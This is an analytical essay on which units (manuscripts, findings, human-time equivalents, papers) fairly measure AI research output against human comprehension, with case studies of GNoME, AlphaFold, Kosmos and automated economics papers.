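# Choosing units for comparing human and machine knowledge output

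## What is compared, and what a good unit must do

Universities, funders and governments measure research by counting units such as papers, patents, citations or hours of work. A rough unit was usually good enough when people both wrote and read the papers. Software built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write text and code) now drafts papers, proves theorems and proposes experiments, often faster than specialists can take in the results. People describe this by saying that machines produce more knowledge than humans can follow, but measuring the size of that gap requires choosing a unit first.

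The measured size of a release of new mathematics can depend heavily on the unit used to count it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published the work of an unreleased model. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, produced from about 4,000 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, sort the same material by what it achieved. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 234. Ninety of its proofs settle problems that AI systems ranked among the 500 most important in mathematics, and at least three are of the kind that wins a Fields Medal. All of these counts of the output are correct, but the largest (722) is about 240 times the smallest (3).

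Percentages also hide the choice of unit. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of the release comes with a complete computer-checked proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives the fraction as 300 main results over 719 manuscripts (its count of manuscripts is three lower). A reader who took the 42 percent as a share of the 372 results would arrive at 156 checked proofs, about half the real number.

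### What AI research systems do

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous research agent as a system, run by a language model, that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. The stage may be finding ideas, reading the literature, running experiments, analysing data or writing the paper. Some systems do all of these. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these systems, The AI Scientist, wrote complete papers for roughly $15 each, and that another, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or one every 2.3 hours. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reserves the term "scientist" for systems that also design experiments, interpret them and revise their hypotheses.

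Producing research material no longer requires a purpose-built system. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave ordinary commercial coding agents a field or topic, a folder of papers and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in five theoretical areas and 8 proposed programmes of laboratory work, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month.

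Proof assistants and text embeddings both come up in attempts to count such output more carefully. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to compare that statement with the theorem in the paper, because the software has no access to what the author meant. Ordinary prose has no equivalent checker, so people use text embeddings, a much weaker tool. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts on similar subjects have lists that are close together. A program can measure the distance between two lists and treat all abstracts within some chosen distance as one idea. Whoever chooses the distance therefore decides how many ideas are counted, and closeness does not show whether a text is true.

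### Output, comprehension and the gap ratio

Raw output is everything a system produces in a period, with errors and duplicates still in it. Comprehension is what human experts take in over the same period, counted in the same unit as the output. The gap ratio divides one by the other:

G = P / C

P is machine output per year, C is human comprehension per year, and G is the ratio P/C. P equals raw output when the unit is as crude as a manuscript, but it is smaller when an item must be correct or new to count. At G = 1 the experts keep pace, while at G = 10 machines produce ten items for every one the experts comprehend.

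"Take in" needs a standard too. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, distinguish being able to explain a claim and its limits, being able to challenge the claim and if necessary reject it, and the community being able to continue the work without the AI system. Each added requirement makes C smaller and G larger. Using a result meets none of them. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of why it works, and *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) draws the parallel with chess engines, whose moves players trust because the engine wins. If use counted as comprehension, C could equal P even if nobody in the field understood the results.

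Gusev and Bernal Neira give enough numbers for a rough estimate of G. They allow three working days to check one item for correctness, novelty and usefulness, so their 53 items would take one person 159 working days, or more than seven months. Suppose the agents needed four weeks (20 working days) to produce them. One reviewer can check about 6.7 items in that time, so G = 53/6.7, or about 8. This estimate depends on the checking time, and Gusev and Bernal Neira think three days is short for a careful check. At six days, G doubles to 16. It also depends on the number of reviewers, since C here is for only one. With eight reviewers, G would fall to about 1. A gap ratio should therefore be reported with the group of experts as well as the unit.

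It is easy to use different units on the two sides without noticing. In a hypothetical field, machines write 1,200 papers a year and experts come to understand 60 new ideas a year. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 papers per idea, which is not a gap ratio because the units differ. If each machine idea appears in eight papers, the 1,200 papers contain 150 ideas, and in ideas G = 150/60 = 2.5. If the experts got their 60 ideas by reading 300 of the papers, then in papers G = 1,200/300 = 4. Both are proper gap ratios. The ratio in ideas reflects how many ideas the experts never encounter, and the ratio in papers reflects how much they leave unread. The 20 is the 2.5 multiplied by eight papers per idea, so it would rise to 40 if the machines split every paper in two, even with no new ideas.

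A ratio can also use the same unit on both sides and still not be a gap ratio. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. The human workdays measure labour, not comprehension, so the ratio would still be 3.1 if nobody read what the agents found.

### Flows and stocks

P and C are flows, or amounts per year. The backlog of results that no expert has absorbed is a stock, the amount accumulated by a given date, and it grows by P − C each year. A field with P = 100 and C = 50 has the same gap ratio, G, as a field with P = 10,000 and C = 5,000, but the first adds 50 items to its backlog each year and the second adds 5,000. When G falls to 1, the backlog stops growing but does not shrink.

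Heidari and Mohseni distinguish the stock of verified findings, which have passed a check that the community accepts, from the stock of understood findings, which members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. They point out that the understood share falls if output grows faster than people's capacity to absorb it. Suppose a field starts with 1,000 verified findings, 900 of them understood. Every year its researchers verify 200 more and come to understand 50 more, so G = 4.

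| Year | Verified | Understood | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1,150 | 57.5% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 1,900 | 38% |

With these flows, the share falls towards 1/G, here 25 percent, but takes decades to get there. For a long time, the share is much higher in the stock than in the flow.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that nobody forgets. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) treats knowledge as a stock that also shrinks as ideas and techniques fall out of circulation. If 2 percent of the understood findings were lost each year because the people who understood them retired without successors, the number understood could not rise above 2,500, where the yearly loss equals the yearly gain of 50. Because the archive keeps growing, the understood share would fall towards zero.

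### Five tests for a unit

A good unit applies to both human and machine output. Its count stays the same when someone splits the same content into smaller pieces, repeats what people already know, or adds false results. It also gives important items more weight than trivial ones.

The token, the fragment of a word in which language models read and write, fails as a unit of comparison. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an August 2026 run in which an Anthropic model wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics on the Riemann zeta function. Mathematicians then read the argument and condensed it. They came away with an argument, which cannot sensibly be measured in tokens, so P has a value in this unit and C has none.

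The October release shows how a count of manuscripts fails the splitting test. It had 722 manuscripts for 372 families of results, so the count would have fallen by nearly half if OpenAI had put each family into a single document. This failure does not distort G if every paper shrinks by half and experts read twice as many, because the factor of two cancels. It does distort G when machines split their output while C rests on an old estimate of how many full-length papers a specialist reads.

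Copying is harder for outsiders to detect. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a partly automated screening of 700 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 candidate solutions. Graders examined 200, judged 63 correct and 13 meaningful, and found mostly rediscoveries. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found that only 38 percent had any reported method for checking novelty. For the rest, an outsider has little basis for estimating how much of the raw output was already in the literature.

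The rule about false results depends on who checks, and how strictly. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built a tool to certify lower bounds for a standard set of 289 optimisation problems, and first reported success on 269. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, 188 of the original certificates still passed, and a new campaign reached 203. The audit did not show any of the bounds to be false, but it did find that some of the justifications were invalid. A count of "correct" results therefore means little unless the check is named. A more useful notion is the verified result, a claim that has passed a stated check, such as a proof assistant or an independent replication.

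Importance is the most awkward of the five because someone has to choose the weights. If all 372 results have a weight of 1, the three outstanding ones make up less than 1 percent of the total, but if those three have a weight of 100 each, they make up 45 percent. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that expert reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. The list of 500 top problems rests on the opinion of AI systems. A weighted count is probably closer to what most people mean by knowledge, but it is the count that two honest people are least likely to reproduce.

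*Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* offers an unusual unit, the memory space that objects occupy in a knowledge base. Splitting an object hardly changes the total, since two halves take up about as much room as the whole. Copies don't inflate it if the base stores each object once. But the unit is better suited to planning storage than to comparing knowledge, because a false claim takes up as many bytes as a true one, a dull table takes up far more than a short and famous theorem, and nobody can say how many bytes an expert understood last year.

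A failed test counts against a unit only for some purposes. A journal editor deciding how many referees to recruit should count false papers and duplicates, because somebody must read them before anyone can reject them. The manuscript is therefore a fine unit for the editor, though it is close to useless for a historian of mathematics.

### When producers choose the unit

Goodhart's law states that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) credits the statement to Goodhart's 1984 work and lists several ways this happens, including deliberate gaming. The risk is greatest where producers choose the unit others judge them by. A company can publish its most flattering count and then direct its systems to raise it. Google DeepMind, for example, presented 2.2 million predicted crystals as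 centuries of human work. OpenAI, however, disclosed in October that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which makes its 372 successes an unflattering 9 percent.

Human researchers have worked under such targets for decades. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) covers 17 million papers published since 2000 in 23 fields, where researchers are judged mainly by papers and citations. It finds that author counts rose and readability fell as the number of papers grew. Goodhart's law would predict these trends, but they cannot prove that the incentive was the cause, since harder subjects would also make papers harder to read. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) introduces a new citation score and predicts that researchers would cheat it by soliciting citations from strangers, publishing under several versions of their name, or rotating their affiliations.

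Measures of comprehension can be inflated too, which people who worry about inflated machine output tend to overlook. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn against tying careers to how much reviewing a person does, because reviewers would be tempted to sign off on work they had never read, and an outsider cannot tell those signatures from real reviews. A field that counted signatures as comprehension could report a gap ratio of 1 while its members had read almost nothing.

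## Years of human work: the case of the 2.2 million crystals

People often describe a large machine output by how long humans would have needed to produce it. This unit, the human-time equivalent, is the number of items divided by the rate at which people used to produce items of the same kind:

T = N / r

The number of years of human work, T, is the number of items, N, divided by the human rate per year, r. If chemists used to find 100 compounds a year and a machine finds 1,000, its output equals ten years of their work. T is in years of the whole field's work if r is the field's rate, and in person-years if r is one person's rate. Ten years of work by a field of 500 people is 5,000 person-years.

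The unit doesn't affect the gap ratio when all the items are of one kind. Suppose machines find 1,000 compounds a year and experts come to understand 50. In compounds, G = 1,000/50 = 20. In years, with r = 100 compounds a year, G = 10/0.5, which is also 20 because r cancels. Human time becomes useful when the output is mixed, because crystals and theorems can both be measured in the months they would have taken people. Adding those months gives more weight to a proof that would have taken someone a decade than to one that would have taken an afternoon. However, the time an item would have taken can be very different from its value.

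### Where the 800 years comes from

In November 2023 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced the results of GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a crystal is stable. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, put the total at 2.2 million new crystals, "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They do not show the calculation, but they do mention that computational methods had found 28,000 new materials over the previous decade. That is enough for a reconstruction:

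28,000 / 10 = 2,800 materials a year

2,200,000 / 2,800 ≈ 786 years

The answer is so close to "nearly 800" that DeepMind probably reached its figure this way.

GNoME generated more than a billion candidates by replacing some of the elements in known crystals with others. A second method started from chemical formulas alone. The network estimated each candidate's energy and filtered out the unpromising ones. The team then checked the rest with density functional theory, a standard way of calculating a material's energy from quantum mechanics, and trained the network on the results before the next round. The 2.2 million crystals had therefore been checked by calculation, but nobody had made them.

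A crystal counts as stable here if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other crystals on the list. Chemists say that such a crystal lies on the convex hull. The 2.2 million passed this test against the crystals already known. But the new crystals must also be compared with each other, and Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that only 381,000 remain on the hull once all the new ones join the list. The 28,000 human finds were on the hull when they were found, so the fairer comparison is with the 381,000, which come to 136 years. The other 650 years come from crystals that are less stable than the alternatives, according to GNoME's own results.

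| What is counted | Number | Time at 2,800 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stable against the old list | 2,200,000 | 786 years |
| Still stable on the new list | about 380,000 | 136 years |
| Already made by other laboratories | 736 | about 3 months |

The bottom row applies a rate for finding crystals by computer, 2,800 a year, to 736 crystals that people made in laboratories, which is much slower. Merchant and Cubuk write that a single stable crystal can take months of experiments. If each took one team three months, the 736 would represent 184 years of work, instead of the three months in that row.

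GNoME saved nobody any work on the 736 crystals, because other laboratories made them without seeing its predictions. Its candidates came from databases as they stood in March 2021. The laboratories made their crystals after that date, and Merchant and colleagues later found the 736 matches in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main catalogue of experimental results. The matches are still good evidence that many of the predictions are accurate, as are later additions to the Materials Project, a large open database of mostly calculated materials. Of the 3,182 compositions that researchers added to it after the same date, GNoME had already found 2,202, and 91 percent of those had the right structure.

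### What chemists found in the database

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the crystals as experimental chemists would. They checked the first 250 of 2,047 entries in one archive for obvious problems, then picked ten entries at random from the full database of 384,870. They found a known structure that matched each of the ten.

In most matches, the known crystal had the same arrangement of atoms as the predicted one but different elements, so a match doesn't mean that the compound itself was known. In many others, the prediction put two very similar elements, such as terbium and samarium, in separate fixed positions where a real crystal would mix them at random. This error arises because GNoME's energy calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero. At the temperatures at which chemists make these compounds, the elements usually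 mix, and the "new" crystal is a disordered version of a known one.

Cheetham and Seshadri also counted 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in tiny amounts. At 2,800 a year, these entries account for about six and a half years of the supposed knowledge. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium.

A sample of ten crystals is too small to support a claim about the whole database. If less than 74 percent of the database matched known structures, all ten crystals would match less than 5 percent of the time, so the sample supports a claim about roughly three-quarters of the database. Merchant and colleagues used software to sort their crystals by structure type and found 45,500 new types, so at least 12 percent of the crystals have a new type. If exactly 12 percent did, a random sample of ten would include none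 of them about 28 percent of the time. Both findings could therefore be right. The disagreement is probably over whether an ordered version of a known disordered structure counts as new.

The size of the advance also depends on whether crystals or structure types are counted. The new stable crystals number about eight times the 48,000 known before, but the new structure types number only 5.6 times the 8,000 in the Materials Project.

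In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind stood by all the claims in the paper and said that using known structures with different elements was part of the design. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison with human work, because the people who found the 28,000 earlier materials also relied on simple substitutions, so the two counts contain much the same sort of thing. It is a weaker defence of the word "knowledge". Cheetham and Seshadri thought the general approach was sound and the overall compositions credible, and expected the database to contain some really novel compounds, but had not yet found a striking one. They would call the entries "proposed compounds" and reserve "material" for a compound with some demonstrated use.

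Anosova's *Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases* reports that 2,311 files in GNoME's public database have exactly the same text as at least one other file. When atomic positions are rounded to a tenth of an ångström (about a tenth of the distance between neighbouring atoms), 43,624 files, or 11 percent, match at least one other. One group has nine entries with exactly the same geometry but different mixtures of rare-earth elements. These comparisons ignore which elements are present, so a chemist might count some of the duplicates as separate compounds, but the geometries of real compounds of different elements are unlikely to agree to the last digit.

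Deleting all 43,624 files would reduce the 136 years by only 16, so duplication affects the total much less than the choice between 2.2 million and 381,000. A bigger problem for the unit is Anosova's other example, in which a colleague's software generated 2.2 million realistic crystals in 16 hours on a small laptop. "Realistic" is a looser standard than "stable", but the formula uses only a number and a rate, so the laptop's output also comes to 786 years.

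### "New" materials from a robot laboratory

DeepMind's announcement also pointed to A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that made crystals from computer predictions. It tried to make 58 compounds in 17 days, and its researchers reported 43 new ones. Chemists including Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London reanalysed all 43. According to 404 Media, they concluded that the work had discovered no new materials. In their view, A-Lab had misidentified most of its products, and the few it had identified correctly were already known.

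Widdowson and Kurlin (2025), in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, checked the same 43 crystals with a program that measures how different two crystal structures are. They found 42 in the Materials Project, all from before March 2021. The remaining one closely resembled a structure in the experimental catalogue. For eight of the 43, they also found reports of someone making the crystal years or decades earlier, the oldest in 1964.

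Many entries in the Materials Project are hypothetical, so a listed crystal may never have been made. Up to 35 of A-Lab's crystals might be new in the sense that no one had made them before, provided that A-Lab really made what it reported, which Schoop, Palgrave and their colleagues deny. None are new in the sense that no one had proposed them before. At three months of human work per crystal, A-Lab's 17 days were equivalent to between zero and eleven years of human work.

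### How much of GNoME's output people have used

In slides from October 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) still counted 736 GNoME crystals made in laboratories, and also mentioned a synthesis study that had used the database. 苏 (2026), in *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？*, reported that under 0.2 percent of the 380,000 stable predictions had been confirmed experimentally. Since 736/380,000 is 0.19 percent, this is probably the 2023 count again rather than the result of a new survey. It would be unfair to read the percentage as a failure rate, because a crystal that nobody has tried to make is not a wrong prediction. It also doesn't show how many chemists have made something because GNoME suggested it.

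The data seem to reach people. Berkeley Lab describes GNoME as the largest addition of stability data that any group has made to the Materials Project, which has more than 400,000 registered users. But those users may not be able to do much with so long a list. Cheetham told 404 Media that no chemist would live long enough to judge the usefulness of 2.2 million possibilities. Even at one minute per crystal and 2,088 working hours a year, one person would need almost 18 years just to look at them. Schoop pointed out that chemists already had about 50,000 crystalline inorganic compounds and knew the properties of only a fraction of them.

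### A billion years of PhD time

The largest human-time claim concerns AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, described its 200 million predictions as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", according to the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*. The figure assumes that a single structure can take a whole PhD, an assumption VentureBeat attributes to DeepMind. At five years each, 200 million structures come to a billion years. Eight months after the Cambridge talk, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold*, put the same achievement at "hundreds of millions of years" and wrote that a structure often took a year or more. At one year each, the total for the same proteins would be 200 million years, a fifth of the earlier figure.

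These are person-years, whereas GNoME's 800 years are years of work by an entire field. A fair comparison would also use a field-wide rate for AlphaFold. Fortune (2025) reports that scientists had determined about 180,000 protein structures before AlphaFold 2. If that took roughly fifty years, the field averaged 3,600 structures a year and would need about 56,000 years to determine 200 million. That is nearly 18,000 times smaller than a billion.

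None of these totals describes work that AlphaFold saved, because nobody was going to do it. VentureBeat gives the average cost of determining a structure by experiment as $100,000, which makes the price of all 200 million $20 trillion. No government or company would have paid it. To find the work saved, one has to replace the number of items the machine produced with the number that people would otherwise have produced:

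S = M × h

S is the person-time saved, M is the number of items people would have made without the machine, and h is the person-time per item. At 3,600 structures a year, M over a decade is 36,000, or 0.018 percent of AlphaFold's output. If each structure takes five person-years and a prediction could fully replace an experiment, AlphaFold would have saved 180,000 person-years in that decade, about one five-thousandth of the billion person-years.

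The same correction reduces the 800-year figure even more, because a field of constant size cannot save more than ten years of its own work in ten years, however many crystals a machine predicts.

A contribution to knowledge can be large even when S is small. Some of the most useful structures may well be for proteins that no student would have spent a PhD on, and S gives those a value of zero. Hassabis and colleagues offer better evidence of what AlphaFold contributed. They report that more than 3 million researchers have used its database, and that an independent analysis found that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 percent more novel experimental structures. Productive laboratories may be quicker to adopt new tools, so AlphaFold may not have caused all of that increase. But the 40 percent figure compares what researchers actually produced and doesn't depend on the hypothetical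 work of 200 million PhD students.

### Work that people were already doing

Human time makes more sense as a unit when the machine does tasks that people would otherwise do themselves. One example is Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and forming hypotheses before it writes reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) estimate the human equivalent of one run in two ways.

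The first method adds up tasks. They allow 15 minutes to read a paper, two hours for a data analysis and 174 working hours in a month. An average run includes 1,500 papers and 166 analyses, so the sum is

(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 = 707 / 174 ≈ 4.1 months

which agrees with their published figure. More than half of the total is reading. A human expert would probably skip most of the 1,500 papers, and the tally counts them all anyway. It measures how hard Kosmos worked, including any work that a person would have been wise to avoid.

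For the second method, they asked collaborating academic groups how long it would have taken them to reach the same findings. The average was 6.14 months, higher than with the first method, although experts might be expected to give lower estimates because they know what to skip. There were only seven estimates, they varied widely (the standard deviation was 2.49 months), and they came from collaborators instead of outsiders. Still, this is the better question because it is about the findings and was put to people who work on such problems.

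Neither estimate deducts anything for errors. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4 percent of them accurate. Among statements that combined evidence into an interpretation, only 57.9 percent were accurate. A reader therefore has to find the roughly one statement in five that is wrong, and the time this takes should be subtracted from the estimate. The human-time equivalent also fails the copying test. Three of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present reproduce findings that human researchers had already made. Redoing six months of someone's work counts as a full six months in this unit, even though it adds a replication rather than a new finding.

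OpenAI's figures for its own researchers come closest to measuring real replacement. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

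A success rate and a task length give a rough estimate of time saved. If the agents attempt 100 three-hour tasks and succeed at 46 percent of them, the October rate, they save people 138 hours of work. But someone has to check which tasks succeeded, and if that takes half an hour per task, the net saving is 88 hours. At the March rate of 23 percent, the agents would have saved 69 hours before checking and 19 after. The success rate doubled between March and October, while the net saving grew more than fourfold. If checking took 83 minutes per task, there would be no net saving even at the October rate.

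An estimate in hours also depends on who is assumed to do the work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced insider would often be faster, so the same output would be worth fewer hours to their employer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark and workplace estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. The lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those measured inside Google. Benchmark tasks need a clear right answer so that a program can mark them, and a lot of real work has none.

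The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. For a team of ten, that values the agents at about four people. Yet agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or 57 workdays per day for the team of ten. Counting runtime as human work therefore gives a figure about 14 times the researchers' own valuation.

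Even where human time works well as a unit, it measures labour. OpenAI's agents did best at watching training runs for problems, with a success rate of 79 percent, against 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A person who no longer has to watch a training run gains those hours, but people may learn nothing from an uneventful run. Claims about work-years saved on medical reviews also measure labour, and forecasts of a century of progress in a decade require the further assumption that progress grows as fast as labour does.

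## Papers

Papers exist and can be counted, whereas human time mostly measures work that nobody did. Each paper has a date, named authors and a place in a database, so two people who count the papers in one journal for one year should get the same number. Papers come from nearly every academic field, and both people and machines now write them. Few other units let a ministry compare its chemists with its historians, or this year with 1990.

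For most of the time since the first scientific journals appeared in the 1660s, the number of papers rose along with other signs of progress, such as the precision of instruments and the range of diseases that doctors could treat. Researchers had generally learned more in a field with ten times as many papers, even if some papers added more than others.

The link between the number of papers and scientific progress now looks weaker. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) discusses a "production-progress gap", in which the number of papers grew by orders of magnitude over the past century while measures of breakthroughs and of disruption (how far new work displaces old) levelled off. Some researchers dispute that progress has slowed, partly because they distrust the measures of it, but they don't dispute the growth in papers.

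### The least publishable unit

Researchers joke about the "least publishable unit", the smallest piece of work that a journal will accept. The habit behind the joke is real. A team that follows 900 patients and records their sleep, mood and blood pressure can publish one paper or three, and three look better on a CV. The patients and the conclusions are the same either way, so the paper fails the splitting test. A simple formula shows the problem:

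N = F × k

The number of papers in a field (N) is the number of separate findings (F) times the average number of papers per finding (k). If N doubles while k rises from 1 to 1.6, F grows by only 25 percent. We can't tell from N alone whether the growth came from more findings or more papers per finding.

Human authors can't raise k very far, because every extra paper takes weeks to write. The finance professors Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov avoided most of that writing time by using a language model. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, they searched company accounts for patterns that might predict share returns and found more than 30,000 candidates. They tested these, compared them with 200 patterns already in the literature, and kept 95. The model then wrote four papers about each one, producing 380 papers in roughly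 12 hours, or about one every two minutes.

In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2025), the four papers about each pattern report the same results but offer different theories to explain them. The number of findings, F, is therefore 95, and the number of papers per finding, k, is 4. Novy-Marx and Velikov chose the value of k, and an earlier version used three papers per pattern. Going from three to four adds 95 papers and no new pattern. An expert who read one paper on each pattern would have met every finding after 95 papers. If the field's experts read only those 95 papers in a year, the gap ratio would be 4 in papers and 1 in findings.

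Four theories of the same pattern might be worth more than one if anyone had tested them. The model wrote each theory after the pattern was known and then presented it as a hypothesis, a practice called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). The same data therefore could not have proved the theories wrong, and since all four fit it equally well, it gives no reason to prefer any of them. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), the published version, warns that others could use the method for HARKing on an industrial scale. The 95 patterns passed demanding statistical tests, so the papers do have content, but about a quarter as much as one would expect from their number.

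### Researchers who use AI

Most papers that involve AI still have human authors. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi and colleagues measured how much more such authors produce, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from three repositories. According to a summary by Castellacci and colleagues, output rose by 23.7 to 89.3 percent after researchers started using language models, depending on the field and the author's background. The gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among people whose first language is not English.

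At least some of those extra papers probably contain extra findings. A biologist who writes English slowly may have results that would never have been published without a language model's help, and publishing them raises F as well as N. A researcher who uses the same model to turn one study into two papers raises only k. Both cases would appear in the data as an increase in output.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint of the same study, compares the complexity of each manuscript's language with peer reviewers' assessments. More complex writing went with better assessments in manuscripts written without a language model, but with worse ones in manuscripts that showed signs of one. The preprint concludes that elaborate machine prose often hides weak research. Reviewers' dislike of machine prose may explain part of the reversal, since Castellacci and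 colleagues cite evidence that disclosing AI assistance lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Under either explanation, editors can no longer treat polished prose as a sign of good research and have to judge the argument itself.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied a longer period and a broader range of AI. They trained a language model to recognise research that used AI and ran it on 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025, of which it identified 310,957, or 0.75 percent. Much of this work used older machine-learning methods, such as neural networks that classify images, rather than chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

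The same study found that the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues turned papers into text embeddings, took samples of AI papers and of other papers, and measured how widely each sample spread. The typical AI sample was 4.63 percent narrower. Their summary describes this as AI shrinking the volume of topics that scientists study, which is easy to misread as meaning that science as a whole covers a 4.63 percent narrower range than before. The figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are under 1 percent of the total. They found that the most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI work concentrates in areas with plenty of data.

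A diameter does not grow in proportion to the number of papers, because a new paper that lands between two old ones adds nothing to it. Multiplying the two results, three times as many papers and a range 4.63 percent narrower for each batch, therefore does not show that the papers cover 2.88 times as much ground. A narrower range also does not show that the papers are duplicates. Whether machines keep producing the same ideas is a separate question with its own evidence.

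Both studies are about people who chose to use AI, and neither measures systems that do research on their own. People who adopt a new tool early may be more ambitious or better funded than those who don't, and would have published more anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues dealt with this by comparing adopters with similar non-adopters and by following the same authors before and after they adopted. This removes differences between authors that stay constant, such as talent, but not differences that appear at the moment of adoption. For example, someone with five finished projects and no time to write them up has a good reason to start using a language model then.

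In the study by Hao and colleagues, high output may also make a scientist more likely to be classed as an AI user. Suppose every paper had a 0.75 percent chance of involving AI, and one such paper was enough to class its author as a user. A scientist with 3 papers would have a 2 percent chance of joining the AI group, and one with 30 papers a 20 percent chance. The AI group would then be more productive on average even if AI had no effect. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers looked alike. That makes a real effect more likely, but such scientists can still diverge later for reasons unrelated to AI, so the factor of three is best read as an upper estimate.

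In economics, AI use spread without an immediate jump in the field's total output. For *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) ran economics papers through a commercial detector. It flagged at least one passage as machine-written in almost 50 percent of recent papers on the preprint server arXiv and about 25 percent of recent working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. It flagged almost none of the papers from 2022, so false alarms are probably rare. In June 2026 Goldsmith-Pinkham found little sign of a boom in the number of papers, but that had begun to change by September. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports substantial growth in working papers, though unevenly across outlets, and a less dramatic rise in submissions to conferences and journals. A study covered in EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower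 Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026) found only weak evidence that AI had raised economists' average output of working papers.

### Papers that machines write

When a machine does the whole job, selection among human authors no longer matters, and the question becomes how much each paper is worth. The largest test so far is Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), which the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott and colleagues run at the University of Zurich. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, a coding agent proposes a question about a government policy, downloads public data, writes and runs the analysis, drafts the paper and revises it after criticism from other models, all without human intervention. *HLER* (2026), which presents a rival system that keeps people involved, identifies invented hypotheses and weak feasibility checks as problems with full automation.

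APE's papers then enter a tournament against human papers, in which a language model picks the better of two papers. Human papers win 82.9 percent of these matches. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) compared 912 APE papers with 41 papers from two leading economics journals to find out whether the machines' weakness lay in their ideas or their execution. Models trained on past publication decisions judged each idea from a short summary, without seeing the results, and another model scored the execution of the full paper. The APE papers scored lower on both, and ideas accounted for about 71 percent of the gap. Only 7 of the 912, or 0.8 percent, beat the median human paper on both measures. About a quarter of the human papers would do the same if the two scores were unrelated.

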